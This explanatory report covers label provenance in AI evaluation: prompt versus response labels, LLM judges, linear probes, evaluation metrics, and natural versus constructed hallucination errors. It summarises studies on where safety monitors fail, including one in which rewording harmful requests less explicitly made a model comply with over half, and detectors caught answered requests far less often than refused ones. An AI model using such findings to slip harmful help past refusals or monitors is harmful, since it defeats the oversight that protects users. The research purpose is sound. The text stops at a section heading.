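# Labels on Prompts, Human-Written Text and Model-Generated Responses: What Each Supports in AI Evaluation, and When Response Labels Need Their Own Validation

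## What a label in a model evaluation records

A language model is a program that receives text, called the prompt, and continues it with text of its own, called the response. Companies, academics and government institutes evaluate these models by running them on a set of prompts and scoring the responses. Many of the scores are based on labels, which are short verdicts such as "harmful", "false" or "deceptive", one for each example. Researchers also use labelled examples to build detectors, including small classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input instead of its words.

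Two answers in a model evaluation can both be labelled "false" for quite different reasons. A pharmacist may have read one and found an error. The other may come from a run in which a researcher told a model to answer wrongly and then labelled everything it wrote "false" without reading it. Some labels apply instead to the question, which a dataset can mark as dangerous before any model has answered it. Label provenance is the record of what a label attaches to, who or what wrote that text, and how the label was assigned. The central question is which claims about a model each kind of label supports. The answer matters to anyone who substitutes one kind for another, because Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, found that labels on prompts and labels on responses often disagree.

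### Evaluations and judges

Large evaluations often run without a person reading each response. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies that work on testing AI, has published guidance for outside testers. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "automated evaluation" for tests in which software grades the responses. The software is often another language model, which is then called a judge.

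Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, write a judge as a function, J(x, c) = y, which takes an item x and a criterion c and returns a verdict y. The verdict therefore depends on the choice of both item and criterion. The same answer can pass on politeness and fail on accuracy, so a "fail" means little unless the criterion is recorded with it. If x contains only the user's question, even a skilled judge can't give a verdict about the answer.

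Many judges return a score on a scale, which researchers then convert to a yes or no by choosing a threshold. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), for example, counts a response as harmful if its judge score is 3 or more and harmless otherwise. The label therefore depends on the threshold as well as the judge, because a different threshold would change which responses count as harmful even with the same scores.

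Under the network's guidance, evaluators should first set a working definition of the measurement construct, the specific concept or capability the test should measure, because it limits the claims the results can support. "Recognises questions about dangerous drug combinations" and "gives correct advice about drug combinations" are different constructs, and the second needs labels on advice. The guidance also calls for checking automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

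### How researchers train and test a probe

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input and predicts a label. In *Probing Classifiers*, a standard critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) distinguishes the original model and its training data from the probe and its own labelled dataset.

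To build a probe, a researcher runs the model over labeled texts and saves the activations from a chosen layer at a chosen token. The model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then trains a classifier, usually logistic regression, to predict each text's label from its activations, a list of numbers h. Logistic regression multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds the products and a constant b to get a score z = w·h + b, and converts the score into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Researchers call this a linear probe because the score is a weighted sum.

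Training uses the labels to set the weights. Suppose an activation list had only two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5, and the current weights were 2 and −1 with b = −0.5. The score is then 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the probability of "false" is about 0.73. The penalty, called the logistic or cross-entropy loss, is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, if the example is labeled "false", and −ln 0.27, about 1.31, if it is labeled "true". Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty over all the examples. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, fits a separate linear probe of this kind at each of six layers.

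The labels are the only part of the procedure that refers to falsehood. If the answers marked "false" are also shorter than the rest, weights that track length will lower the penalty too, and nothing in the fitting favors weights that track falsehood over weights that track length.

The choice of token also matters because it limits what information the activations can hold. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) probes activations from just before the model generates its first token, when only the prompt can have shaped them. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) probes activations at the last token of a finished response. But the token position does not determine what the label is about. A researcher can pair activations from the end of the prompt with a label on either the prompt or the later response, and the two pairings train different probes.

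Researchers test a probe on examples left out of its training. Five-fold cross-validation is a common method, and *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* also uses it. The researcher splits the examples into five parts with about the same share of each label, trains on four, tests on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been the test set, and averages the five scores. When a dataset has several responses to one prompt, a probe could do well on prompts it saw in training without picking up anything about the responses. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026), an audit of safety classifiers, therefore puts all responses to a prompt in the same set, either training or test.

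Even with a careful split, the held-out examples come from the same dataset as the training examples, so their labels were produced in the same way. A high score therefore shows only that the probe can reproduce the same kind of labels on the same kind of texts, which is the most important limitation for label provenance. Belinkov formally expresses a probe's measured performance as a function of the probe, its dataset and the original model, and adds that datasets are imperfect proxies for the tasks they represent.

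The control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, is a partial safeguard. They trained the same kind of probe on the same inputs with random labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of 5 points, and most of its success is probably memorisation. The control is less useful against a misleading cue. If false answers are shorter in the dataset, a probe that tracks length will still appear selective, because the random labels are unrelated to length.

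According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting models, a probe can provide evidence that a model's activations contain some information and can help with early detection, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information. To show that, researchers have to intervene, for instance by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the model's output changes.

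### The three questions of label provenance

A patient might ask, "I'm on warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" Taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner, raises the risk of bleeding. A doctor tells the patient to avoid ibuprofen and ask about other painkillers. A language model, given the same question, answers that ibuprofen is fine at normal doses.

A label may describe a prompt or a model's response. If a dataset marks the patient's question "high risk", that is a prompt label, which is fixed before anybody answers and stays the same whichever model receives the question. The label "false" on the model's answer is a response label, and it covers what one model wrote on one occasion. A second model might give the doctor's advice, and its response would need its own label. In Mishra and colleagues' notation, the prompt label depends on the prompt alone, while the "interaction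 label" depends on both the prompt and the model. *ForeSight* (2026), a study of early risk monitoring, assigns its harmfulness labels only after the model has finished its response, so that they describe the output.

**Who or what wrote the text?** A researcher can run either the doctor's or the model's answer to the patient through the model and save the activations. Text is on-policy if the model under study wrote it, and off-policy if a person or another model did. With off-policy text, the model is processing words that it might never have produced.

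Texts that contain errors also differ in how they were produced. The model's bad advice about ibuprofen is a natural response because the model wrote it in the course of its ordinary task, with no instruction to err. If a researcher seeks more such errors by picking questions that the model tends to get wrong, or by withholding a leaflet that it needs, the result is an elicited response. The error is still the model's, but the rate of errors is partly the researcher's doing. If the researcher changes "avoid" to "take" in the doctor's reply, or tells the model to write a wrong answer, the text is a constructed example, because the error is deliberate. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of tests for hallucination detectors (programs that look for unsupported statements in a model's output), sorts those tests along similar lines into natural, semi-natural and synthetic. It uses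 "provenance" only for this distinction, a narrower sense than in label provenance.

A label can come from reading an item or from the condition that produced it. A pharmacist who reads a model's answer about two drugs, looks them up and writes "false" has labelled the answer by reading it. If a researcher tells the model to answer wrongly and files the output under "false", the label is inherited from the instruction. Chen and colleagues define inherited labels precisely. Let C be the condition that produced an item, such as the instruction the model received. The label y is inherited if it is a function of C, y = g(C), rather than the result of a reading that was blind to C.

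A model told to give bad advice may refuse, or give sound advice with a silly reason attached, and its response will still inherit the label "false". Chen and colleagues are more interested in the case where every inherited label is correct. If the instruction also makes the answers short and blunt, a program that only counts words could reproduce all the labels, so a judge's agreement with them is not evidence that it can recognise bad medical advice. Labelling responses by reading them can introduce bias. A pharmacist who knows that an answer came from the "answer wrongly" run may go looking for an error and find one. Blind reading guards against this by hiding the condition and the model from the reader.

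Labels may also come from one or more judge models. *ForeSight* uses three, and its main experiments include only the responses on which all three agree. That probably makes the labels cleaner, but it leaves out the borderline responses where a detector would have the most trouble. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* uses two public datasets labeled by human annotators and a third, Aegis 2.0, which records the source of each label. From Aegis it takes only the labels assigned by a jury of language models, to avoid mixing sources within that dataset.

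Put together, the warfarin question can yield five labels.

| Label | Attached to | Author of the text | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High risk" | The question | The patient | A reading of the question |
| "False" | The doctor's answer, with "avoid" changed to "take" | A doctor, then a researcher | Inherited from the edit |
| "False" | The model's answer to the bare question | The model under study | A pharmacist's blind reading |
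| "False" | The model's answer after an instruction to be wrong | The model under study | Inherited from the instruction |
| "False" | The model's answer after an instruction to be wrong | The model under study | A pharmacist's blind reading |

Only the pharmacist's label on the answer to the bare question can be used directly to estimate how often the model misleads patients, and the estimate requires many such questions of the kind patients really ask. The other labels may still be useful, for example for training a detector, but that needs its own evidence.

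### Precision, recall and agreement

Suppose 1,000 responses include 40 harmful ones. A detector flags 60 responses, and 30 of those are harmful. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 30 out of 60, or 0.50. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the detector finds, 30 out of 40, or 0.75. Which matters more depends on the purpose. The international network's guidance gives the example of a hiring tool, where a firm may care about recall to avoid missing strong candidates, or about precision to keep out unqualified ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.60. It stays low if either precision or recall is low.

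Plain accuracy is a poor measure in such a case. The detector makes 40 mistakes (30 false alarms and 10 misses), so it is 96% accurate. A detector that never flags anything would also make 40 mistakes and have the same accuracy.

Precision, recall and F1 depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a response. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it does not depend on a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

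AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when harmful cases are rare. The detector above catches 75% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 30 of the 960 harmless ones, about 3%. With 40 harmful responses in 1,000, its precision is 0.50. In a set with 500 of each, the same two rates would give a precision of about 0.96. AUROC is the same in both sets as long as the scores within each class have the same distribution. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, reflects the difference. It summarises precision across all levels of recall, and random guessing scores roughly the share of harmful cases, here 0.04. Mishra and colleagues prefer AUPRC and F1 for the harmful class because harmful responses are scarce in their data.

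Cohen's kappa, written κ, compares two sets of labels on the same items and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each flag 10 of 100 items and agree on 90, they both flagged 5, both passed 85, and each flagged 5 that the other passed. If each had flagged 10% at random, they would both flag an item with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Had each rater flagged 50 items and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. The same 90% agreement can therefore give quite different kappas, and kappas from datasets with different shares of positives are hard to compare.

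Kappa measures agreement, so two pharmacists who share the same mistaken belief about warfarin would still get a perfect kappa of 1. A low kappa between two pharmacists who read the same answer suggests a hard case or vague instructions. If one label is on the patient's question and the other is on the model's answer, a low kappa may only mean that the two labels describe different things.

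## Labels on prompts and labels on responses

Mishra and colleagues separate the prompt label, y_p, from the response label, y. They set y_p to 1 if the dataset that supplied the prompt marks it as malicious, and y to 1 if the response complies with a malicious intent. In their example, someone asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password, a prompt with y_p = 1. One model declines and offers help for people locked out of their own network, so its response has y = 0. Another starts listing steps, so its response has y = 1, and all three labels are correct.

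Models usually generate text partly at random, so the prompt and the model together don't determine y. Saying that a model complies with a prompt is therefore a claim about how often it does so. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) samples eight responses to each prompt and counts the prompt as answered if at least one of them complies. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, a single sample will miss this 90% of the time, while eight samples will include a compliant answer with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

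### Seven models on the same prompts

Mishra and colleagues took 6,000 prompts from four public sources and ran each through seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Three were from Google's Gemma family, two from Meta's Llama and two from Alibaba's Qwen, with sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then labeled whether each response complied with a malicious intent. The team dropped 56 prompt-response pairs that had no clear label, which left 41,944.

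The judge marked 1,535 pairs (3.66%) as harmful, while the source datasets label 53% of the prompts malicious. The prompt and response labels agree on 50.46% of pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06.

An unreliable judge could produce a gap like this, so two people also labelled 1,050 of the pairs, 150 for each model.

| Labels compared on the 1,050 pairs | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| First person and second person | 92.57% | 0.664 |
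| First person and judge | 95.43% | 0.825 |
| Second person and judge | 92.57% | 0.667 |
| Prompt label and judge | 62.76% | 0.272 |
| Prompt label and first person | 61.05% | 0.238 |
| Prompt label and second person | 57.43% | 0.170 |

All three raters gave the same label on 948 pairs. The two people differed mainly in their threshold for calling a response harmful. The first labeled 161 responses harmful and the second 103, while the judge labeled 163. Both people agreed with the prompt labels even less than the judge did, so the judge isn't the cause of the gap. The prompt labels look better here than in the full corpus, but the audited pairs also contain far more harmful responses. The judge found 163, and a simple random sample would have included about 38.

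The same prompts produced different rates of harmful responses, from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B. Only 509 of the 6,000 prompts drew a harmful response from any model. Of those 509, 159 drew one from exactly one model and 18 (3.5%) from all seven. Failures partly followed model family. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models failed and no other model did.

These counts limit what any label on the prompt could achieve. A filter that blocked exactly those 509 prompts would stop 7 × 509 = 3,563 pairs, of which 1,535 are harmful, so its precision would be 43%. The other 57% are safe responses to prompts on which a different model failed, and a prompt label cannot be used to separate them from the harmful responses.

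Differences between models can be much larger than this. *SafeTune* (2026) compared four models of roughly a billion parameters on prompts likely to lead to harmful answers, taking three responses from each model to each prompt. It reports harmful rates of 46.7% for Qwen3.5 0.8B, 29.2% for Gemma3 1B, 5.6% for Llama3.2 1B and 2.9% for Deepseek-R1 1.5B. Prompt labels can't explain this sixteenfold range, because all four models received the same prompts.

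### Precision when harmful responses are rare

An evaluator who has only prompt labels might use them as response labels, counting every response to a malicious prompt as harmful. In the seven-model corpus, this would mark about 22,216 of the 41,944 pairs (53%) as harmful. Only 1,535 responses (3.66%) are harmful, so even if all of them followed malicious prompts, precision could not exceed 1,535 / 22,216, or 6.9%. In general, precision can't exceed the share of harmful responses divided by the share of malicious prompts.

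The actual precision can be calculated from the published agreement figure. Let t be the number of harmful responses to malicious prompts. The two labels disagree on the 22,216 − t safe responses to malicious prompts and the 1,535 − t harmful responses to benign ones. These disagreements make up 49.54% of the corpus, or 20,779 pairs, which gives t ≈ 1,486.

| | Harmful response | Safe response | Total |
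|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt labelled malicious | 1,486 | 20,730 | 22,216 |
| Prompt labelled benign | 49 | 19,679 | 19,728 |
| Total | 1,535 | 40,409 | 41,944 |

The 56 dropped pairs may not have been evenly spread, so the counts inside the table could be off by a few dozen. Precision is about 6.7% and recall is about 97%. An evaluator who used the prompt labels this way would find nearly every harmful response, along with about 14 safe responses for each harmful one.

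The table also shows that kappa is only 0.06 almost entirely because the two labels have different base rates. With 53% of prompts malicious and 3.66% of responses harmful, agreement could not have exceeded 50.7%, nor kappa 0.065, even if every harmful response had followed a malicious prompt. The prompt label is informative about risk, since malicious prompts drew harmful responses more than twenty times as often as benign prompts did, but it is a very poor substitute for the response label.

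Some of that 97% recall results from the question the judge was asked, because a response can hardly comply with a malicious intent if the prompt has none.

### Different meanings of "malicious"

The most serious objection to the comparison, which Mishra and colleagues raise themselves, is that their sources use "malicious" to mean different things. In AdvBench it means that the prompt is a harmful instruction, while in deepset and xTRam1 it means prompt injection, an attempt to make a model ignore its developer's instructions. Injections account for 2,658 of the 3,178 malicious prompts (84%) in their table of sources. An injection can succeed and still produce a harmless response, so part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the datasets were built to record.

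The paper doesn't split its agreement figures by source, but its totals give a rough upper limit for AdvBench, which supplied 520 prompts and so about 3,640 pairs. Even if all 1,535 harmful responses had been answers to AdvBench prompts, the precision of the prompt label on those pairs would be only 42%. Most responses to these plainly harmful instructions were therefore safe.

A better comparison uses one definition for both labels, as *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) does. Trained annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts covering a range of severities, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each one. Annotators then scored prompts and responses separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, using the same scale from 0 (safe) to 3 (high). They gave 854 prompts and 141 responses a score of at least 1. The labels differed even on the same scale, and the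 prompt label, used as a response label, had a precision of 12.8% and a recall of 77.3%.

In one respect, the prompt label was a worse guide to response harm here than in the seven-model corpus. Harmful prompts drew harmful responses 12.8% of the time and safe prompts 8.1% of the time (32 of 396), a small difference. One reason is probably that Hu and colleagues score the content of a response regardless of what the user intended. For example, a prompt stating that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument first used in early modern Europe scored 0. The response explained how the device crushed fingers and broke bones, and scored 2 for violence, though some readers would call it an ordinary history answer. Of the 32 harmful responses to safe prompts, 29 scored 1 and none scored 3, so an evaluator who cares only about the most severe content would have missed nothing by looking at prompts alone.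 That finding rests on only seven responses with a score of 3.

Hu and colleagues also gave six other models the same 600 public prompts. The share of harmful responses ranged from 8.0% for gpt-oss-120b to 20.2% for grok-4. These percentages are rough because a GPT-5 grader labelled the responses, and its F1 on the human-labelled corpus was only 0.31 for responses, compared with 0.87 for prompts.

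### How much the response adds

The text of a prompt, like its label, may be a poor guide to the response label. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five safety classifiers on their response labels, using both the prompt and the response as input. The best was Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, with an AUPRC of 0.885 on the test set. When the researchers withheld the response at test time, its AUPRC fell to 0.052, barely above the 0.036 expected from random guessing.

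The response adds a good deal of information for all five classifiers. Most of the gain comes early, since they reached about 85–95% of their full AUPRC with the first 30% of the response. The experiment doesn't show that the prompt contains almost no information about the outcome, because Llama Guard was trained with responses and then tested without them. The other four classifiers, trained the same way, still reached an AUPRC of 0.38 to 0.51 from the prompt alone, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 with the response. A classifier trained only on prompts might do better than 0.51, but the study didn't train one, as Mishra and colleagues acknowledge.

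### When the prompt label is the right one

Prompt labels are useful for many questions about requests. A company may want to know how many of its users ask for help with weapons, or which requests to stop before using any computation on an answer. A researcher measuring how often a model refuses harmless questions first needs to know which questions are harmless. A prompt label also remains valid when the company replaces its model.

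Safety can also be a reason to use prompt labels. Karne tested Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, on 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks. The model complied with 60 of the original requests at least once in eight samples. Karne then had the requests rewritten to be less explicit without changing their intent, and the model complied with more than half. A "safe" response label from the first test would have been correct but a poor predictor of the response to the rewritten request. An operator worried about persistent users therefore has some reason to act on the request itself. The main drawback is that other users lose all the safe answers they would have received.

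But prompt labels can be wrong about the prompts themselves. WildGuardMix is a large set of prompts that researchers use to train safety classifiers. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled a set of its prompts and agreed with the original labels on 72.5%. They judged 15.2% of the prompts harmful although the dataset labelled them safe, and 12.3% safe although it labelled them harmful.

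### Harmfulness and refusal as separate probe targets

A typical training set for a probe pairs harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers. Every example labelled "harmful" could also be labelled "refused", so it's impossible to tell from training alone whether the probe has learned to detect harmfulness or refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, pulled the two apart using prompts on which the model misbehaved. They worked with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and saved activations at two tokens. The first is the last token of the user's instruction. The second comes slightly later, after the fixed formatting tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, and is the last one before the response. At each layer they averaged the activations for refused harmful prompts and for accepted harmless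 prompts, which gave two centres, and scored a new prompt with activation h as

s(h) = cos(h, refused-harmful centre) − cos(h, accepted-harmless centre)

where cos is cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A positive score puts the prompt nearer the refused harmful ones.

They then scored harmful prompts that the model had accepted and harmless prompts that it had refused. At the last instruction token, accepted harmful prompts mostly fell on the harmful side and refused harmless prompts on the harmless side, so the activations there followed harmfulness. At the last token before the response, the pattern reversed, so the activations there followed refusal.

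To test whether the model used these signals, Zhao and colleagues added a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction to its activations. Both could cause refusals on ordinary harmless requests, so they could still have been the same thing. The researchers therefore appended a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is fairly good evidence that the two directions have different functions, at least in these models.

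Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard from the score at the last instruction token, hoping to catch harmful requests that a model accepts. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, a separate team from the one behind the seven-model corpus, retested it on 15 models. Their main test uses disagreements between models. Take two models, A and B, and only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the AUROC of A's harm score for predicting A's refusals on those prompts, and π_BA the same for B. If both scores depended only on the prompt, the two models would rank the prompts identically while their refusals were exact opposites, so an AUROC of 0.6 for A would mean 0.4 for B. The statistic

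Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

would then be 0. It is positive if each model's score follows that model's own refusals.

The median Π was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last token before the response, with the same 200 training prompts and the same scoring rule. The model's own probability of opening with a refusal phrase, used as a comparison, gave 0.45. The same set of labels had produced a detector that mostly tracked the request at the last instruction token and one that mostly tracked the model's decision at the last token before the response. This result supports Zhao and colleagues' distinction on a much wider set of models.

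On requests reworded to look more or less harmful than they were, Latent Guard itself did worse than a simple classifier that counted words and word pairs. Its AUROC at the instruction token was 0.65, against 0.75 for the word-count classifier, when both had 2,000 training examples per class. A linear probe reached 0.81, but a text classifier with no access to the model's activations reached 0.79. So reading the model's activations may add little when the aim is to judge the request. At the same rate of false alarms, the score just before the response caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar attribute much of that difference to refusals that their keyword search had missed.

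"Not refused" is also a different label from "harmful response". In an audit of 135 replies that the keyword search had counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in unusual words.

### What a probe trained on prompt labels detects

A researcher who trains a probe on prompt labels can claim that it detects harmful requests, within the range of prompts tested. To claim that it detects when the model is about to comply, the researcher needs labels on that same model's responses.

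Published probe studies don't always distinguish labels on prompts from labels on responses. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small neural networks on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and reported F1 scores of 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. They describe the task as detecting harmful prompts, but also note that BeaverTails evaluates the harmfulness of responses while AEGIS 2.0 evaluates prompts. The similar scores on those two datasets therefore measure success at different tasks. Neither score shows whether Llama-3.1-8B would have given a harmful answer, because the labels don't record what it would have written.

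*Learning to Stay Safe* reports an AUROC above 0.9 for a probe on activations from before the first word of the response. The paper describes the finding as showing that "harmful intent" is predictable, which is a claim about the prompt label, y_p. It also describes the probe's output as the probability that the input will elicit a harmful response, which is a claim about the response label, y. A high AUROC supports only the claim about the kind of label used to train and test the probe.

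The difference matters most on requests that the model answers. Karne trained two probes on 3,000 WildGuardMix prompts and set each to flag 1% of ordinary user prompts. On the less explicit versions of the harmful requests, the linear probe caught 67% of those that Gemma refused but only 21% of those it answered. The second probe, which can use every token of the prompt, caught 71% and 22%. Both had an AUROC above 0.9 for telling the harmful requests from ordinary ones. All seven detectors in the study, including four that use only the text, did worse on answered requests than on refused ones, by factors of 1.1 to 6.4. Karne's explanation is that both the model and the detectors respond to how bluntly a request is worded. A benchmark with only prompt labels would miss this gap because it counts harmful requests the same whether or not the model would answer them.

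Conversely, a detector can predict a prompt's label from the model's tendency to refuse. *Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares how likely a model is to open with a refusal and with an agreement. Despite its name, the method doesn't use activations. Averaged over five datasets of harmful content, its F1 ranged from 79% to 86% across eight models. It works because models usually refuse prompts labeled harmful in the datasets. By construction, though, it will give a low score to a harmful request that the model is inclined to accept.

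Researchers can predict harmful responses in two ways. *SafeSwitch* (2025) combines two probes, one for whether the request is unsafe and another for whether the model will comply. The seven-model corpus shows why the second probe matters. In that corpus, 53% of prompts were malicious, but only about 6.7% of the responses to them were harmful. Those harmful responses were about 3.6% of all responses (0.53 × 0.067) and accounted for nearly all the harm in the corpus. *SafeSwitch* reports an F1 above 90%, and found that predictions of compliance improved once the model had produced a few tokens. *ForeSight* instead trains a predictor to infer its response labels directly from the activations at the first step of generation. Those labels are specific to the model that wrote the responses, so anyone who retrains or replaces that model would have to collect new ones.

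## Human-written, constructed and natural errors

Researchers who want to label errors in responses need responses that contain them, and these can be scarce. Only 3.66% of the responses in the seven-model corpus were harmful, so a reader would go through about 27 of them to find one harmful example. Many researchers instead make the errors themselves, by editing correct text or telling a model to write something false, so they already know where each error is. But a detector may do well on these errors for reasons that don't carry over to the errors that models make on their own.

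Most of the evidence comes from research on hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements in a model's output.

### Natural, elicited and constructed errors

Belikova and Rykov classify benchmarks, or standard test sets, as natural, semi-natural or synthetic. In RAGTruth, a natural benchmark, models wrote responses from source documents and annotators looked for errors afterwards. Semi-natural benchmarks contain elicited responses. PsiloQA withholds the passage that a model needs to answer a question, and HaluEval-Wild selects real user queries that are likely to cause mistakes. Synthetic benchmarks contain constructed examples. FAVA-Bench inserts factual errors into text, while HaluEval, a popular benchmark from 2023, has ChatGPT write wrong answers and then filters them.

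Natural errors are closest to what users would see, but their number and type vary between models and tasks, and the researcher has little control over either. A sample of elicited errors will contain too many of the kinds that the eliciting conditions provoke. The mix of constructed errors depends on the procedure that made them.

Belikova and Rykov write the score of a detector d on a benchmark B as

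S(d; B) = E[μ(ℓ̂, ℓ)]

where ℓ is the benchmark's label for an item, ℓ̂ is the detector's verdict, μ is the benchmark's metric, and E is the average over items drawn from the benchmark. The items include the errors, so a different way of producing errors can change S even if the detector stays the same. An F1 of 0.95 is therefore a fact about a detector and a benchmark together. Two scores are directly comparable only if the benchmarks have similar items, label definitions and metrics.

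### Borderline cases

Suppose an editor takes a journalist's summary of a news story and changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday". The result is a constructed example because the error is deliberate, even though people wrote every word. If the journalist had confused the days by accident, the error would be a natural human one, but we could not use it to estimate how often a model makes such mistakes.

An editor can also create an error by changing the source instead of the response. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, took a reply that called Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century and changed its source to describe him as one of the least well known. The reply is still true, but it now contradicts its source. This too is a constructed example, and its label applies to the source and reply as a pair.

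A false statement is also constructed if the model under study wrote it on request, so text can be on-policy without being natural. Such requests sometimes fail. *HAD* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to insert errors into correct outputs, and only 82.3% of the results passed an automatic check.

The hardest case is a natural answer that a researcher selected because it looked wrong. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026; a different team from that of *A Judge Should Know What Changed*) used this kind of selection for its benchmark, TRIVIA+. The team put questions to a large commercial model and kept the questions where its answer shared almost no wording with the reference answer. Two smaller models then answered the same questions. Nobody altered the answers, so the errors are natural, but the share of wrong answers (35%) can't be used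 to estimate how often these models err. For the two smaller models, the procedure is closer to elicitation, because the team chose questions that another model had apparently failed. The selection doesn't seem to have made the errors easier to detect, since detectors' AUROC varied by no more than 0.05 between answers with different amounts of shared wording.

### Training on one kind of error and testing on another

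CH-Wang and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison of natural and constructed errors as training data for probes. They used three tasks in which a reader can check the response against a source: summarising a news article, replying in a conversation using a given fact, and describing a restaurant from a list of attributes.

Llama-2-13B, a Meta model, wrote the natural responses. Three annotators marked the shortest stretches of text that the source didn't support, and a token counted as an error if at least two of them marked it. The researchers chose the number of worked examples in the prompt to get a mixture of sound and unsound responses, so these errors are partly elicited, and their frequency (28% of summaries, 70% of replies and 54% of restaurant descriptions) isn't the model's ordinary error rate.

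The constructed sets started from human-written reference texts. For news, the team used BUMP, an existing dataset in which people had edited reference summaries to introduce errors. For the other two tasks, the team changed the source instead of the response. ChatGPT rewrote the facts behind the conversation replies, and people checked the rewrites and corrected the failures. For the restaurant descriptions, the team removed attributes or swapped in others at random, then checked that the description no longer matched the attributes.

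The table gives F1 for deciding whether a whole response contains an error.

| Trained on | Tested on | News summaries | Conversation replies | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Constructed | Natural | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Natural | Constructed | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Constructed | Constructed | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Random guessing | Natural | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

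On natural errors, the probes trained on constructed errors scored 9 to 19 points lower than those trained on natural ones. The restaurant probe trained on constructed errors did no better than CH-Wang and colleagues' baseline, which guesses at random with the rate of flagging tuned to give the best F1, and the conversation probe beat the baseline by just 4 points. Only the news probe had learned much that helped with natural errors. Guessing can give a high F1 when errors are common, because a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of errors, p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). For restaurant descriptions, where p is 0.54, that is 0.70. The restaurant probe's F1 on constructed errors was 0.99, so testing it on those alone would have hidden how poorly it detects natural ones.

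A probe trained on natural errors also detected constructed ones well in two of the tasks, but in news its F1 fell to 0.17, which means it missed at least four in five of the inserted errors. When half the items contain errors, as here, F1 = 2r/(1 + r + f), where r is recall and f is the share of sound items wrongly flagged. An F1 of 0.17 therefore implies a recall of at most 0.19, even if f = 1.

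The news results are the least reliable of the three. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest the severe drop may have occurred because their annotators and BUMP's editors followed different instructions. BUMP also has only 1,778 summaries, compared with 4,684 natural ones, which puts a probe trained on it at a disadvantage. The team matched training set sizes in the other two tasks, so size can't explain why constructed errors did worse there.

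In all three tasks, Llama wrote the correct responses in the natural sets, while people wrote those in the constructed sets. When a probe is trained on one set and tested on the other, the errors and the author of the correct responses both change, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

A probe can detect errors using activations from a model other than the one that wrote the text. CH-Wang and colleagues also ran the 13B model's responses through the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2, trained probes on those activations, and found no significant difference in how well the probes detected errors. All three models belong to one family, though, so this doesn't show that text from a person or an unrelated model would work equally well.

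### Why prompted errors can be easy to detect

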